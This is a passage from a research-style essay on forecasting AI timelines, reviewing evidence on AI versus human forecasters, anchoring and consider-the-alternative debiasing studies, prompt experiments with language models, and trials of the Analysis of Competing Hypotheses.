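These results don't contradict the institute's report, which compares AI with superforecasters, not with the market. AI and superforecasters could be equally good, and both slightly better than the market price. Without the correction for multiple tests, Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat that price. Dominus considers it fair to leave out the correction because other people had singled out these two beforehand. That reason holds for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its benchmark in 2024. It is weaker for Cassi's system, which drew attention by topping the leaderboard, partly because of the same results.

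In September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company had cautioned in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that tournament results like these are "more like exhibition results" than strict comparisons. It seems that the best systems are now close to the best people on short-range questions, and that nobody has yet shown which is ahead.

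### Conditional questions

AI forecasters have been weaker on conditional questions, such as how likely a market crash is if a particular party wins an election. Astral Codex Ten, reporting conversations with the institute's staff in 2026, says models did significantly worse on these questions in a test about a year earlier. The staff expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. This account is second-hand, and the institute was preparing a better test.

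The original ForecastBench paper found a related weakness, though in models from 2024. They did poorly on questions about combinations of two events. On single events, the best model had a Brier score of 0.122, compared with 0.096 for superforecasters. Including the combinations changed the scores to 0.130 and 0.076, roughly doubling the gap. The superforecasters had not answered the combination questions, so their second score relies on an estimate that treats the events as independent. If anything, this estimate understates how well they would have done.

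This matters for AI timelines because a forecaster weighing rival hypotheses needs the probability of the milestone under each one, which is a conditional forecast. The institute's staff told Astral Codex Ten that asking an AI system to adopt a fast-timelines view doesn't work, because it raises its numbers on every AI question without working out what the view implies. Such answers would be of little use to a forecaster testing a lead hypothesis against its rivals.

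### From trivia and share prices to AGI

None of these experiments measured anchoring on a distant, poorly defined milestone. The classic studies used questions with known answers, the mobile game's questions were settled within days, and the first ForecastBench results covered horizons of 7 to 180 days. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which means the crowd considers them nearly settled. Forecasters have no comparable price to rely on for AGI, because no crowd has a record of being right about it.

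An anchor might have a stronger pull on AI timelines, because people know less about the answer and the number often comes from a named expert with a persuasive story. But timeline forecasters have months to think, build their own models and read the arguments against a date, whereas participants in the wheel experiment saw a number and had a few moments to answer. We can't tell which of these differences matters more.

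AI forecasters may not provide an independent check either, because models that learn from published forecasts may well repeat the mistakes in them. Astral Codex Ten reports that top human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and that in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

If the anchoring indices from the wheel and the mobile game carried over, moving a famous scenario from 2027 to 2035 would push its readers' forecasts back by about three to five years. The scenario's arguments might justify some of that shift, and only an experiment that varied the date but kept the arguments the same could separate their effect from anchoring.

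## Experiments on thinking of alternatives

People who suspect that a famous date or a favourite theory is influencing them often hear that they should think of reasons it could be wrong, or of other things that could happen. Psychologists have tested this advice since about 1980. Most of their experiments measured whether people became less biased, and only a few measured whether people's probabilities became better calibrated.

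### Writing reasons against an answer

One of the oldest experiments did measure calibration. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave 73 volunteers two-choice general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. For ten questions, the volunteers chose an answer and stated a probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right. For another ten, they first wrote down every reason they could think of for and against both answers and rated how strong each reason was.

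The table covers the 68 people who used the probability scale properly.

| | Without reasons | With reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average stated probability | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence (the difference) | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Calibration error | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |

When these participants didn't write reasons, their Brier score was barely better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. Writing reasons made them a little less confident. They also gave slightly more correct answers, though this could be chance.

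Everyone wrote reasons in the second half, so practice might explain the improvement. Koriat and colleagues found no sign of a practice effect in a second experiment, where 200 people instead chose an answer first and then wrote only one or two reasons.

| Reason written | Calibration error without it | Calibration error with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One for the chosen answer | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| One against it | 0.015 | 0.009 |
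| One of each | 0.012 | 0.006 |

People who wrote one reason for their answer and one against it improved by 0.006, the same amount as people who wrote only a reason against. Koriat and colleagues concluded that only reasons against an answer help, because only the second group's improvement was statistically significant. But since both groups improved equally, the experiment gives little reason to think that adding a supporting reason reduces the benefit. People also found it hard to argue against their own answers. Of the 66 who had to write a reason against their answer, 11 wrote only or mostly reasons for it.

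The second experiment partly replicated the first, and its effect was smaller. Koriat and colleagues suggest that the longer list in the first experiment made people examine the evidence more thoroughly, or that writing the reasons before choosing helped. If the order matters, forecasters should list their reasons before they settle on a date.

*Known Unknowns* (2015) compared this technique with asking people to list what they did not know about a question. It credited the older technique with improving calibration, but found that listing unknowns reduced overconfidence more. Listing unknowns also lowered confidence only on subjects where people had been overconfident. This matters because a technique that makes everybody less sure harms people who were already cautious enough.

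### The opposite, or any other outcome

Two other well-known papers measured bias but not calibration. The first, *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984), studied how people treat evidence about things they already believe. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. People usually find the study that agrees with them more convincing. Telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible did little to change this. It worked better to have them ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite.

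A second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, gave a similar result. Lord and colleagues had 150 participants in total across both experiments. Neither experiment had a right answer to score against, so they can't show that anyone's views became more accurate. But a forecaster could easily use the question. For example, someone impressed by METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed could ask whether they would have trusted the same methods if METR had found no acceleration.

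People who explain why something might happen then judge it more likely, even when they know the explanation is only an exercise. In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) ran three experiments in which participants explained either one hypothetical outcome or two and then judged how likely the outcomes were. Explaining two outcomes reduced the bias even when the second was not the opposite of the first, but only if the second seemed plausible.

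A detailed scenario is a long explanation of one outcome, so readers of *AI 2027* may well have this bias. If Hirt and Markman are right, they could reduce it by working out a different story that they find believable, such as one in which AI speeds up coding but a shortage of chips holds up research. They would not need to imagine that AI progress stops.

It may also matter who thinks of the alternatives. In 1994 the psychologist Derek Koehler found that people who came up with hypotheses themselves were less confident in them than people who were given the same hypotheses by an experimenter. This is probably because people think of rival hypotheses when they come up with their own, but not when they read one.

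### Car experts and a suggested price

The experiment closest to the problem of a lead forecast gave real experts a number that might have been informative. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) sent an experimenter with a ten-year-old Opel to 60 car mechanics and dealers in Germany. He said he was unsure whether a dent was worth repairing and asked what the car was worth. He told some of them he thought it should sell for about 2,800 marks, and others about 5,000. He told half of each group that a friend considered this figure too high (or too low), and asked what arguments there were against it.

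| Price he suggested | Average estimate, no reasons requested | Average estimate, reasons against requested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 marks | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 marks | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Anchoring index | 0.47 | 0.16 |

Thinking of reasons against the suggested price reduced the anchoring index by about two thirds. Earlier researchers had tried to reduce anchoring by warning people about it, but this didn't work.

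However, each of the four groups had only 15 experts. The experts who gave reasons had also heard a second opinion, from the friend, that contradicted the first, and this alone could have changed their estimates. Mussweiler and colleagues point out that experts who thought of more objections to the high price gave lower estimates, but this relationship was weak and did not appear for the low price.

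Reducing anchoring did not necessarily make the estimates more accurate either. An independent expert thought that a dealer would buy the car for 3,300 marks and sell it for 4,500. If 3,300 was the right answer, thinking of objections brought both groups closer to it. If 4,500 was right, thinking of objections made the experts who had heard 5,000 less accurate, and their estimates went from 937 marks too low to 1,370 too low.

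In a second experiment, Mussweiler and colleagues showed 31 students numbers supposedly chosen at random and asked them how likely two German politicians were to succeed. Some students then listed three arguments that success was likely, and others listed three that it was unlikely. The arguments moved estimates in the direction they supported, but the gap between estimates made after high and low anchors did not shrink significantly. With about ten students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate reduction.

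If this pattern is right, thinking of objections shifts a judgement away from an anchor without removing the anchor's influence. The shift may be too small, too large or unnecessary. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge in a note that the method can distort a judgement that was already accurate. A forecaster who lists three reasons why 2027 is too early will probably choose a later date, whether or not *AI 2027* had influenced them.

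The same paper describes an earlier experiment by Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson that had a more encouraging result. People compared the chance of a Republican winning the next US presidential election with the last two digits of their social security number. Those who then gave one reason that went against the number showed no significant anchoring. The Many Labs project did not test this remedy, so the evidence for it comes mostly from small experiments.

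### When the search for alternatives backfires

In a review of the research, Roese and Vohs (2012) conclude that considering alternatives can also reduce hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it was predictable all along. They describe the bias as partly a fixation on a single cause. But considering alternatives can increase the bias instead, depending on how much people have to write.

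In a 2002 study by Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker, participants read about a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and learned who had won. Some then listed two ways the war could have turned out differently, and others listed ten. Listing two was easy and reduced hindsight bias, but people who struggled to list ten became more convinced that the real outcome had been likely. They seem to have taken the difficulty as evidence that there were few alternatives.

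Researchers have found the same reversal in people who keep believing something after learning that the evidence for it was invented. A template that requires ten alternatives to the lead forecast could therefore make forecasters more confident in that forecast. How hard it is to think of alternatives also depends on what someone knows. An economist may easily think of three reasons for slow automation but struggle to think of one for fast progress, and then mistake this lack of knowledge for evidence about AI.

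Another risk is that people find every alternative convincing. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, described exercises in which experts worked through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. Afterwards they gave many of the scenarios higher probabilities, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. The more open-minded experts, who otherwise forecast better, did this more than those committed to one big theory. The exercises did not make forecasts more accurate.

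### Why separate chances can exceed 100%

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory, published in 1994, explains how this happens. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a level of support, *s*, which is the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is:

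P(A rather than B) = *s*(A) ÷ [*s*(A) + *s*(B)]

If A consists of two separate cases, A₁ and A₂, naming them usually increases the support and never reduces it:

*s*(A) ≤ *s*(A₁) + *s*(A₂)

Tversky and Koehler asked students for the probability that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. When they asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the average answers were 22%, 18% and 33%, a total of 73%. Their formula makes any two-way comparison add up to 100%, so probabilities can total more than 100% only when someone divides the possibilities into three or more parts and judges each against "everything else".

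By contrast, people underestimate possibilities that nobody names. In 1978 Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people how often various faults stop a car from starting. With a full list, people gave about 8% to "all other problems". When the researchers removed three categories that had received 39% in total, "all other problems" should have risen to 47%, but it rose to only 14%. For the same reason, forecasters who set aside some weight for hypotheses they have not thought of probably set aside too little.

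Suppose a forecaster estimates the probability that a milestone will arrive in each of four periods, considering them one at a time, and the estimates total 130%.

| Milestone first arrives | Stated chance | Rescaled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2030 | 35% | 27% |
| 2030–2034 | 40% | 31% |
| 2035–2044 | 30% | 23% |
| 2045 or later, or never | 25% | 19% |
| Total | 130% | 100% |

A moderate bias is enough to push the total to 130%. If four periods each deserve a support of 1, the alternative to any one of them deserves 3, and each period should get a probability of 25%. If people give the vague phrase "any other time" a support of only 2.08, each period gets 1 ÷ 3.08, or 32.5%, and the four add up to 130%.

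The forecaster rescales the answers by dividing each by 1.3. Without rescaling, if we spread each stated chance evenly over its period and add them up from the top, the running total passes 50% in late 2031. After rescaling, the median is late 2033.

Rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 100%, but the result still depends on how the forecaster divided up the future. Suppose they had split the last row in two and given 20% to 2045–2064 and 15% to anything later, including never. The total would be 140%, and the rescaled chance of arrival before 2035 would fall from 58% to 54%, although the forecaster had learned nothing new. Splitting the early years more finely would raise that chance. To check for this effect, the forecaster can ask directly whether the milestone will arrive before 2035 or not. If the answer is far from the rescaled figure, the divisions are influencing the result,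 but the check doesn't show which figure is better.

### Averaging a first and a second estimate

Forecasters can make a second estimate and average it with the first instead of replacing the first. This helps when the two estimates have different errors.

As with correlated questions, two equally accurate estimates whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 contain only about as much information as 1.05 independent ones. Averaging them reduces a typical error of eight years only to 7.8 years. With a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to about 1.33 independent estimates, and the error falls to 6.9 years. People who simply guess again tend to repeat much of their first reasoning, so the errors in their two guesses are highly correlated.

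Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig (2009) designed a method to lower that correlation. They asked students to estimate the dates of historical events. Later, they told some of the students to assume that their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether those reasons implied that it was too high or too low, and answer again on that basis. Averaging these students' two answers reduced errors by about 4%. Students who guessed again without these instructions gained almost nothing from averaging. Averaging a first answer with another person's helped more than averaging it with either kind of second guess.

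Chris White and John Antonakis questioned in 2013 whether the method works, and Herzog and Hertwig published a defence of it. Jhang cites several other studies in which people became more accurate by averaging their own estimates. These studies measured the error of single-number estimates, so they don't show that the method improves the calibration of probabilities.

Averaging two AI timeline forecasts equally can give too much weight to an unlikely assumption. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of a milestone by 2035, then assumes that chips will be scarce and gets 30%. The simple average, 45%, is reasonable if the 30% is a second estimate of the overall chance. But if the 30% applies only when chips are scarce, which the forecaster thinks is 20% likely, the mixture formula gives 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30%, or 54%.

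### A workshop for software developers

Teaching people about anchoring has had mixed results. In *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers*, Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen (2018) asked some developers whether they had written more than 1 line of code per hour on their last project, and others whether they had written less than 200. They then asked for the actual number. Of the 410 developers, 118 had just attended a two-to-three-hour workshop on biases in judgement, including anchoring.

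Estimates differed a great deal between countries, so Shepperd and colleagues excluded three countries from the comparison, which left 272 developers.

| First question mentioned | Average estimate, no workshop | Average estimate, workshop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 lines | 92.9 | 37.7 |
| 1 line | 19.2 | 13.2 |
| Anchoring index | 0.37 | 0.12 |

The index fell by two thirds, as it did among the car experts. But estimates also fell in the low-anchor group, which moved them closer to the anchor. The workshop also covered overconfidence and over-optimism, so it may have made developers more modest about their productivity in general. The improvement is smaller in proportional terms. The high-anchor estimates were 4.8 times the low-anchor ones without the workshop and 2.9 times with it.

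Shepperd and colleagues assigned the anchors at random but not the workshop, so the two sets of developers may have differed in other ways. Nobody knew the developers' true productivity, so the researchers could not test accuracy. They also did not check whether the effect lasted beyond that day. They cite a study by Welsh and colleagues in which teaching people about biases reduced their overconfidence but not their anchoring.

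There is better evidence that training can change how people test a hypothesis. Sellier and colleagues (2019) found that debiasing training with practice and personal feedback improved students' decisions in a later business case. The trained students' written answers suggested that they had looked less for evidence confirming their first idea. The study concerned fixation on a hypothesis rather than anchoring on a number.

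### Instructions for language models

Researchers can easily test many versions of the same advice on language models. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave four models from 2024 100 yes/no forecasting questions and compared a plain request for a probability with 37 variations. The table shows how some of these variations changed the Brier score. Negative numbers are improvements.

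| Instruction | Change in Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Consider pros and cons | −0.009 |
| Premortem (imagine that the forecast failed and explain why) | −0.008 |
| Avoid anchoring | +0.001 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| "Propose-Evaluate-Select" | +0.033 |

Only the last two differences are statistically significant, and in both cases the forecasts got worse. The models' average scores were between 0.21 and 0.23, so a rise of 0.03 removes most of their advantage over always answering 50%.

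When told to reason like a Bayesian, the models gave forecasts that were on average 20 points away from 50%, compared with 13 after the plain request. The models had to supply the likelihoods themselves and may have supplied poor ones, so this result doesn't show a flaw in Bayes' rule. The anti-anchoring instruction brought forecasts closer to 50% than any other instruction did. But the plain request gave the models no starting number beyond any in the question itself, so there may have been little anchoring to remove. A second study tested combined instructions and two reasoning models, and found nothing that reliably improved accuracy.

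In a November 2026 paper, Jhang asked models for five weighted estimates instead of one, much as a person might average several of their own estimates. This had mixed effects on anchoring. Jhang also planned 45 tests of several biases in advance. Only one showed an effect clearly larger than the minimum Jhang considered important, and that effect was harmful.

In that test, Jhang told gpt-oss-120b how a situation had turned out and then asked how likely that outcome was, so the answer should have been close to 100%. Asking for five estimates moved the model's answers 10.7 points further from the right answer. One likely reason is that when the right answer is at the end of the scale, any spread among the estimates can only pull their average away from it. Forecasts of nearly certain or nearly impossible events would have the same problem.

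The five estimates also come from a single response, so their errors are probably much more alike than those of Herzog and Hertwig's students, who assumed their first estimate was wrong before making a second. In a pilot on probability puzzles, GPT-4o-mini's average error was 11 points when it gave one answer and 19 when it gave five. The error fell to 7 points when the model committed to one answer before listing five others in ascending order, though each figure comes from only four puzzles.

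## Trials of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is a full procedure for considering alternatives. Richards Heuer, an analyst at the US Central Intelligence Agency, designed it to stop analysts from settling on a favourite explanation and looking mainly for evidence that supports it. Official reviews partly blamed intelligence failures for what went wrong before the attacks of September 2001 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and in 2004 the United States made structured techniques compulsory in intelligence work. A US government handbook from 2009 calls ACH highly effective for large amounts of data, but cites no evidence for this.

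### The procedure

1. List the hypotheses. They should exclude one another and, if possible, cover every outcome.
2. List the evidence that bears on them.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. Work across each row and rate how consistent the item is with each hypothesis, for example from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove items that don't help to tell the hypotheses apart.
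5. Add up the negative ratings in each column and ignore the positive ones. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first.
6. Check whether the ranking would change if a few critical items meant something else.
7. Report the conclusion.
8. Name future events that would favour one hypothesis over another.

Here is a small matrix for three hypotheses about AI progress. The evidence comes from earlier sections, but the ratings are invented.

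| Evidence | Recent trend continues | AI speeds up AI research | AI speeds up coding, but scarce chips hold research back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before | −2 | +2 | −1 |
| AI's time horizon on real work at OpenAI grew more slowly than METR's trend | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| AI models designed no useful tests of AI systems for METR | 0 | −1 | 0 |
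| Anthropic's employees say AI makes them more productive (removed in step 4) | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Total of the negative ratings | −3 | −2 | −1 |

ACH ranks the third hypothesis first, but the sensitivity check shows that this depends on one judgement. If the analyst rates METR's estimate as highly inconsistent with a chip shortage, changing the −1 to −2, the second and third hypotheses tie. They also tie if the analyst counts the positive ratings, because the +2 in the first row then favours "AI speeds up AI research". For step 8, the analyst might write that if chips are the obstacle, a company that suddenly gets many more of them should speed up.

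### Where the tally departs from Bayes' rule

ACH can favour the wrong hypothesis even when every rating is reasonable. Suppose the lead hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.8 and its only rival with 0.2. Several independent items of evidence then arrive, each with a likelihood of 0.4 under the lead and 0.6 under the rival. An analyst might reasonably rate each item as inconsistent with the lead and consistent with the rival.

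| Items seen | Inconsistency score of the lead | Inconsistency score of the rival | Probability of the lead by Bayes' rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 73% |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | 64% |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | 54% |
| 4 | −4 | 0 | 44% |

After two items the lead's weight is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.128 and the rival's is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.072, so the lead still has a probability of 0.64. ACH favors the rival after the first item, while Bayes' rule favors it only after the fourth. ACH's tally leaves out the starting probabilities, so it doesn't count a hypothesis's years of being right in its favor.

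Adding up penalties can be valid. Bayes' rule also becomes a sum if we take logarithms, and since no likelihood is above 1, each logarithm either lowers a hypothesis's score or leaves it unchanged. With natural logarithms, evidence with a likelihood of 0.9 lowers the score by 0.1, a likelihood of 0.4 lowers it by 0.9, and a likelihood of 0.01 lowers it by 4.6. ACH, by contrast, has only three penalties (0, 1 and 2), and it gives a 0 both to evidence that a hypothesis strongly predicts and to evidence unrelated to the hypothesis.

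ACH also does not define "consistent". Analysts may take it to mean the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, or a loose resemblance between the evidence and the hypothesis. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) point out that analysts who agree on everything else can still reach opposite rankings. Suppose five items count weakly against hypothesis A, at −1 each, and three items count more strongly against hypothesis B. A scores −5. An analyst who rates the three items at −2 each gives B a score of −6 and ranks A first. An analyst who reserves −2 for extreme cases rates them at −1 each, which gives B a score of −3 and ranks B first.

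The tally also counts related items as separate evidence. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which ACH users rated two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent. This error got worse when the overlap was made more obvious. In an AI matrix, a rising capabilities index and a rising score on one of the tests in that index would fill two rows, though the second row would add little evidence.

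Despite these faults in its arithmetic, ACH might still help by making people look at evidence they would otherwise have skipped, but only experiments can show whether it does.

### The battleship experiment

In a 1999 experiment by Folker, ACH helped intelligence analysts find the right answer to one problem but not to another.

*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) reports the first direct test of whether ACH reduces confirmation bias. It is usually cited in its 2008 version, whose first author is Paul Lehner. The researchers recruited 24 employees of a large research company, 12 of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, and randomly assigned half of them to ACH. The ACH group began with a written tutorial and practice problems.

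All the participants investigated the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. The Navy had considered three causes: a crewman ramming the powder too hard, a spark from friction, and a bomb planted by the gun captain. Participants read 60 items of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the causes after each round. The researchers had arranged the items so that the early rounds favoured the ramming and bomb explanations, while the evidence as a whole favoured friction.

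Both groups still gave the most points to the rammer at the end. The ACH group raised its average confidence in friction from 23 to 32 points and the other group lowered it from 30 to 29, but in such a small sample that difference could easily be due to chance.

Cheikes and colleagues measured confirmation bias by correlating people's confidence in a hypothesis with how strongly they thought the next round of evidence supported it. A higher correlation suggests more bias.

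| Participants | With ACH | Without ACH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| With experience as analysts | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Without experience | 0.19 | 0.77 |

Neither the overall difference nor the difference among experienced analysts is statistically significant. The large benefit for inexperienced people is significant, but it comes from comparing seven people with five. The test also treated the nine correlations in each group as if each came from different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

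The groups also rated the evidence at different times. ACH users rated each item as they read it, while participants without ACH filled in the matrix at the end, when they had already made up their minds. Cheikes and colleagues found no sign that the delay mattered, but they checked this only among the experienced analysts, and the benefit of ACH appeared among the other participants.

ACH changed how people misread neutral evidence. In the last three rounds, ACH users rated an irrelevant item as positive or negative slightly more often than the comparison group did, 101 times against 78. But the ACH users' mistakes were split about evenly between the two directions, while 61 of the comparison group's 78 treated the item as support. Nobody has established what caused the explosion, so the experiment can't show whether ACH made anyone more accurate.

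### Fifty British analysts

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami gave 50 analysts a problem with a calculable answer. The analysts had about 14 months' experience on average. Half, chosen at random, had just completed their organisation's ACH course and had to use the method. The others took the course afterwards and could work however they liked.

The analysts had to say which of four tribes a detained man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%), how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe, and which of those characteristics the man had. Applying Bayes' rule, and treating the characteristics as independent within each tribe, gives the four tribes probabilities of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

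| Measure | Ideal | Without ACH | With ACH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of the four probabilities | 100% | 154% | 177% |
| Average error per probability | 0 points | 21 points | 26 points |
| Correlation between the analyst's ranking and the right one | 1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Correlation between how useful analysts thought each clue was and how useful it really was | 1 | 0.17 | 0.68 |

The difference in error had a Cohen's *d* (the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread among people) of 0.43 in favour of the analysts without ACH. If we picked one analyst at random from each group, the ACH user would do worse about 62% of the time. But the 95% interval for the difference in error runs from 2 points in ACH's favour to 11 points against it. Mandel and colleagues write that the unaided analysts "performed better", which is true of these 50 people but not firmly established for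 analysts in general.

The last row is the clearest result in the table. ACH users were much better at recognising which clues were informative (*d* = 1.59), but this did not improve their answers. Among unaided analysts, those who judged the clues better tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.42), but among ACH users there was almost no relationship (−0.10). Mandel and colleagues suggest that ACH makes analysts work through the matrix one item at a time but gives them a poor rule for combining what they learned about each hypothesis.

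In 2019 Dhami, Belton and Mandel re-examined the same trial, using what the analysts had written while working. Of the analysts without ACH, 80% had drawn a similar matrix unprompted. Most of the ACH users ignored the instruction to count only evidence against a hypothesis. ACH users were also less likely than the others to use the tribes' shares of the population, as we would expect, since ACH does not include starting probabilities.

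### Correcting probabilities that do not add up

Mandel and colleagues also tested two remedies that don't require analysts to think differently. One corrects each person's probabilities so that they add up to 100%, and the other averages several people's answers.

The correction replaced the analyst's numbers with the closest coherent set, measured by the smallest sum of squared changes. If an analyst gives 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 20 points too high, so the method subtracts 5 points from each, which gives 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. If the subtraction would push a number below zero, the method sets it to zero and takes the rest from the others.

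This correction reduces the sum of squared errors whichever hypothesis is true. If the third is true, the errors before correction are 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3, and the correction reduces the sum of their squares from 0.58 to 0.57. If the first is true, the sum falls from 0.98 to 0.97. The reduction is 0.01 whichever hypothesis is true, because it equals the sum of the squared changes (4 × 0.05²). It is larger for people whose totals are further from 100%. Dividing each number by the total, as in the earlier AI example with four periods, does not always reduce the sum. Here, it would raise the sum from 0.58 to 0.60 if the third hypothesis is true.

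The guarantee holds only if one of the listed hypotheses is true. If an AI forecaster's list leaves out the real explanation, making the listed probabilities add up to 100% can make the forecast worse.

The next table compares the average error of answers to the tribe problem. The two rows marked with an asterisk are calculated from the correct answers, not taken from the experiment.

| Answer | Average error |
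| --- | --- |
| Random numbers | 33 points |
| Analysts' original answers | 23 points |
| Random numbers after correction | 21 points |
| Analysts' answers after correction | 15 points |
| 25% for every tribe* | 13.5 points |
| Analysts' answers divided by their total | 13 points |
| Each tribe's share of the population* | 9.5 points |
| Average of all 50 analysts' corrected answers | 9 points |

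Correction removed 35% of the error, and correction and averaging together removed 61%. Averaging the answers of just three analysts gave most of the benefit. Giving more weight to analysts whose original answers were more coherent did not improve the average.

However, much of this improvement requires no knowledge of the case. After correction, the typical analyst was still slightly less accurate than someone who said 25% for every tribe. Even the average of all 50 analysts' answers was barely more accurate than the answer of someone who copied the population shares and ignored all 12 clues. The analysts did know something, because averaging their answers steadily improved the ranking of the tribes, and averaging random numbers could not have done that. But each analyst's answers contained so little information about the ranking that the experiment had a poor chance of detecting any difference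 between ACH and unaided judgement.

After correction, the two groups' errors differed by only about 1 point. The ACH group's disadvantage came mostly from totals that were too high, which an analyst using ACH can correct with simple arithmetic.

### Trials with other people and other evidence

In an experiment published in 2019, Martha Whitesmith tested the version of ACH that the UK government teaches, using a more realistic case based on intelligence about Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. Her participants were seven intelligence staff and 39 people from King's College London, according to a reader's notes on the annotation website Hypothesis (2024). ACH had no significant effect on the share of participants who showed confirmation bias, or on the share who gave too much weight to information because it came first or last.

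With so few people, though, Whitesmith could easily have missed a useful benefit. She calculated that her experiment had a 78% chance of detecting a large effect (a *d* of 0.8), but only 45% for a medium one (0.5) and 23% for a small one (0.3).

In a larger trial from 2020, 191 law students in the Netherlands and Belgium received a case with a possibly guilty suspect and chose what to investigate. One group learned ACH, and the other received information about cognitive bias. Both groups chose more questions that could clear the suspect than questions that could incriminate him, and the two groups' final ratings of his guilt did not differ. If students already look for evidence against the obvious conclusion, ACH has little bias left to remove. The trial had no control group that received neither kind of instruction, so it shows only that ACH was no better than information about bias.

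In another 2020 experiment, Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin had 147 Canadians estimate the probabilities of three hypotheses before and after using ACH. Karvetski and Mandel report that the participants' probabilities became less coherent, and that their accuracy did not differ significantly from a comparison group's. Averages of several people's answers were more accurate before ACH than after it, and the gap grew with group size. ACH may therefore make people's mistakes more alike, which would be a drawback for anyone combining forecasts.

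Karvetski and Mandel then tested whether ACH does better with vague evidence. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates and randomly assigned them to ACH or to no technique. In six cases, participants decided whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. For each case they had a background check, with one of these described as "likely" or "highly likely", and statements from two informants with official ratings such as "fairly reliable".

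These cases have no right answer, so the researchers checked each participant's answers against that participant's own numbers. Before seeing any case, participants said what probability they attached to each phrase and rating. Suppose someone thinks that "likely" means 75%, that a poorly known informant is right 55% of the time and that a completely reliable one is right 95% of the time. If the background check says the person is likely a street artist, the poorly known informant agrees and the completely reliable one says gang member, Bayes' rule gives an 84% chance of a gang member. Someone who then answers 70% for gang member and 40% for street artist has adjusted too little for the evidence, and their probabilities add up to 110%.

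ACH gave no advantage on any of the tests. In both groups, the two probabilities tended to add up to more than 100%, and people gave different answers to cases with the same structure and adjusted their estimates too little in response to the evidence. ACH users also tended to rate statements from an informant of unknown reliability as favouring whatever the informant claimed, even though such statements are little more informative than a coin toss.

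### Turning the matrix on its side

Two later experiments tested parts of ACH. In the first, researchers gave 161 students and staff at a British university the same ready-made ratings in one of three layouts: Heuer's matrix, a matrix with the hypotheses in rows, or text. They designed the main problem so that people who counted only supporting evidence would choose a different hypothesis from those who gave weight to the evidence against. Overall, 57% counted only supporting evidence. This was significantly less common with the hypotheses in rows, but not with Heuer's matrix. Rows let people read all the evidence on one hypothesis from left to right.

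The second experiment gave similar problems to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets who had no training in ACH. About 66% weighed evidence for and against each hypothesis, 19% used only evidence for, and 15% used only evidence against, as ACH recommends. The researchers then changed the credibility of some evidence in a way that should have changed the answer. Of the people who weighed both kinds of evidence, 98% responded correctly, compared with 73% of those who used only evidence for and 33% of those who used only evidence against. The last group had only nine people, and participants chose their own strategies, so people who are careless about credibility may prefer to use only evidence against. Still, the result doesn't support ACH's rule of counting only the evidence against each hypothesis.

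### Replies in ACH's defence

John Wilcox and David Mandel reviewed seven papers on ACH in 2024 and concluded that it has little or no overall benefit and may do harm. They recommended that intelligence agencies stop requiring it. Mandel co-wrote four of the seven papers, so they are not fully independent evidence, but the other researchers did not find a clear overall benefit either.

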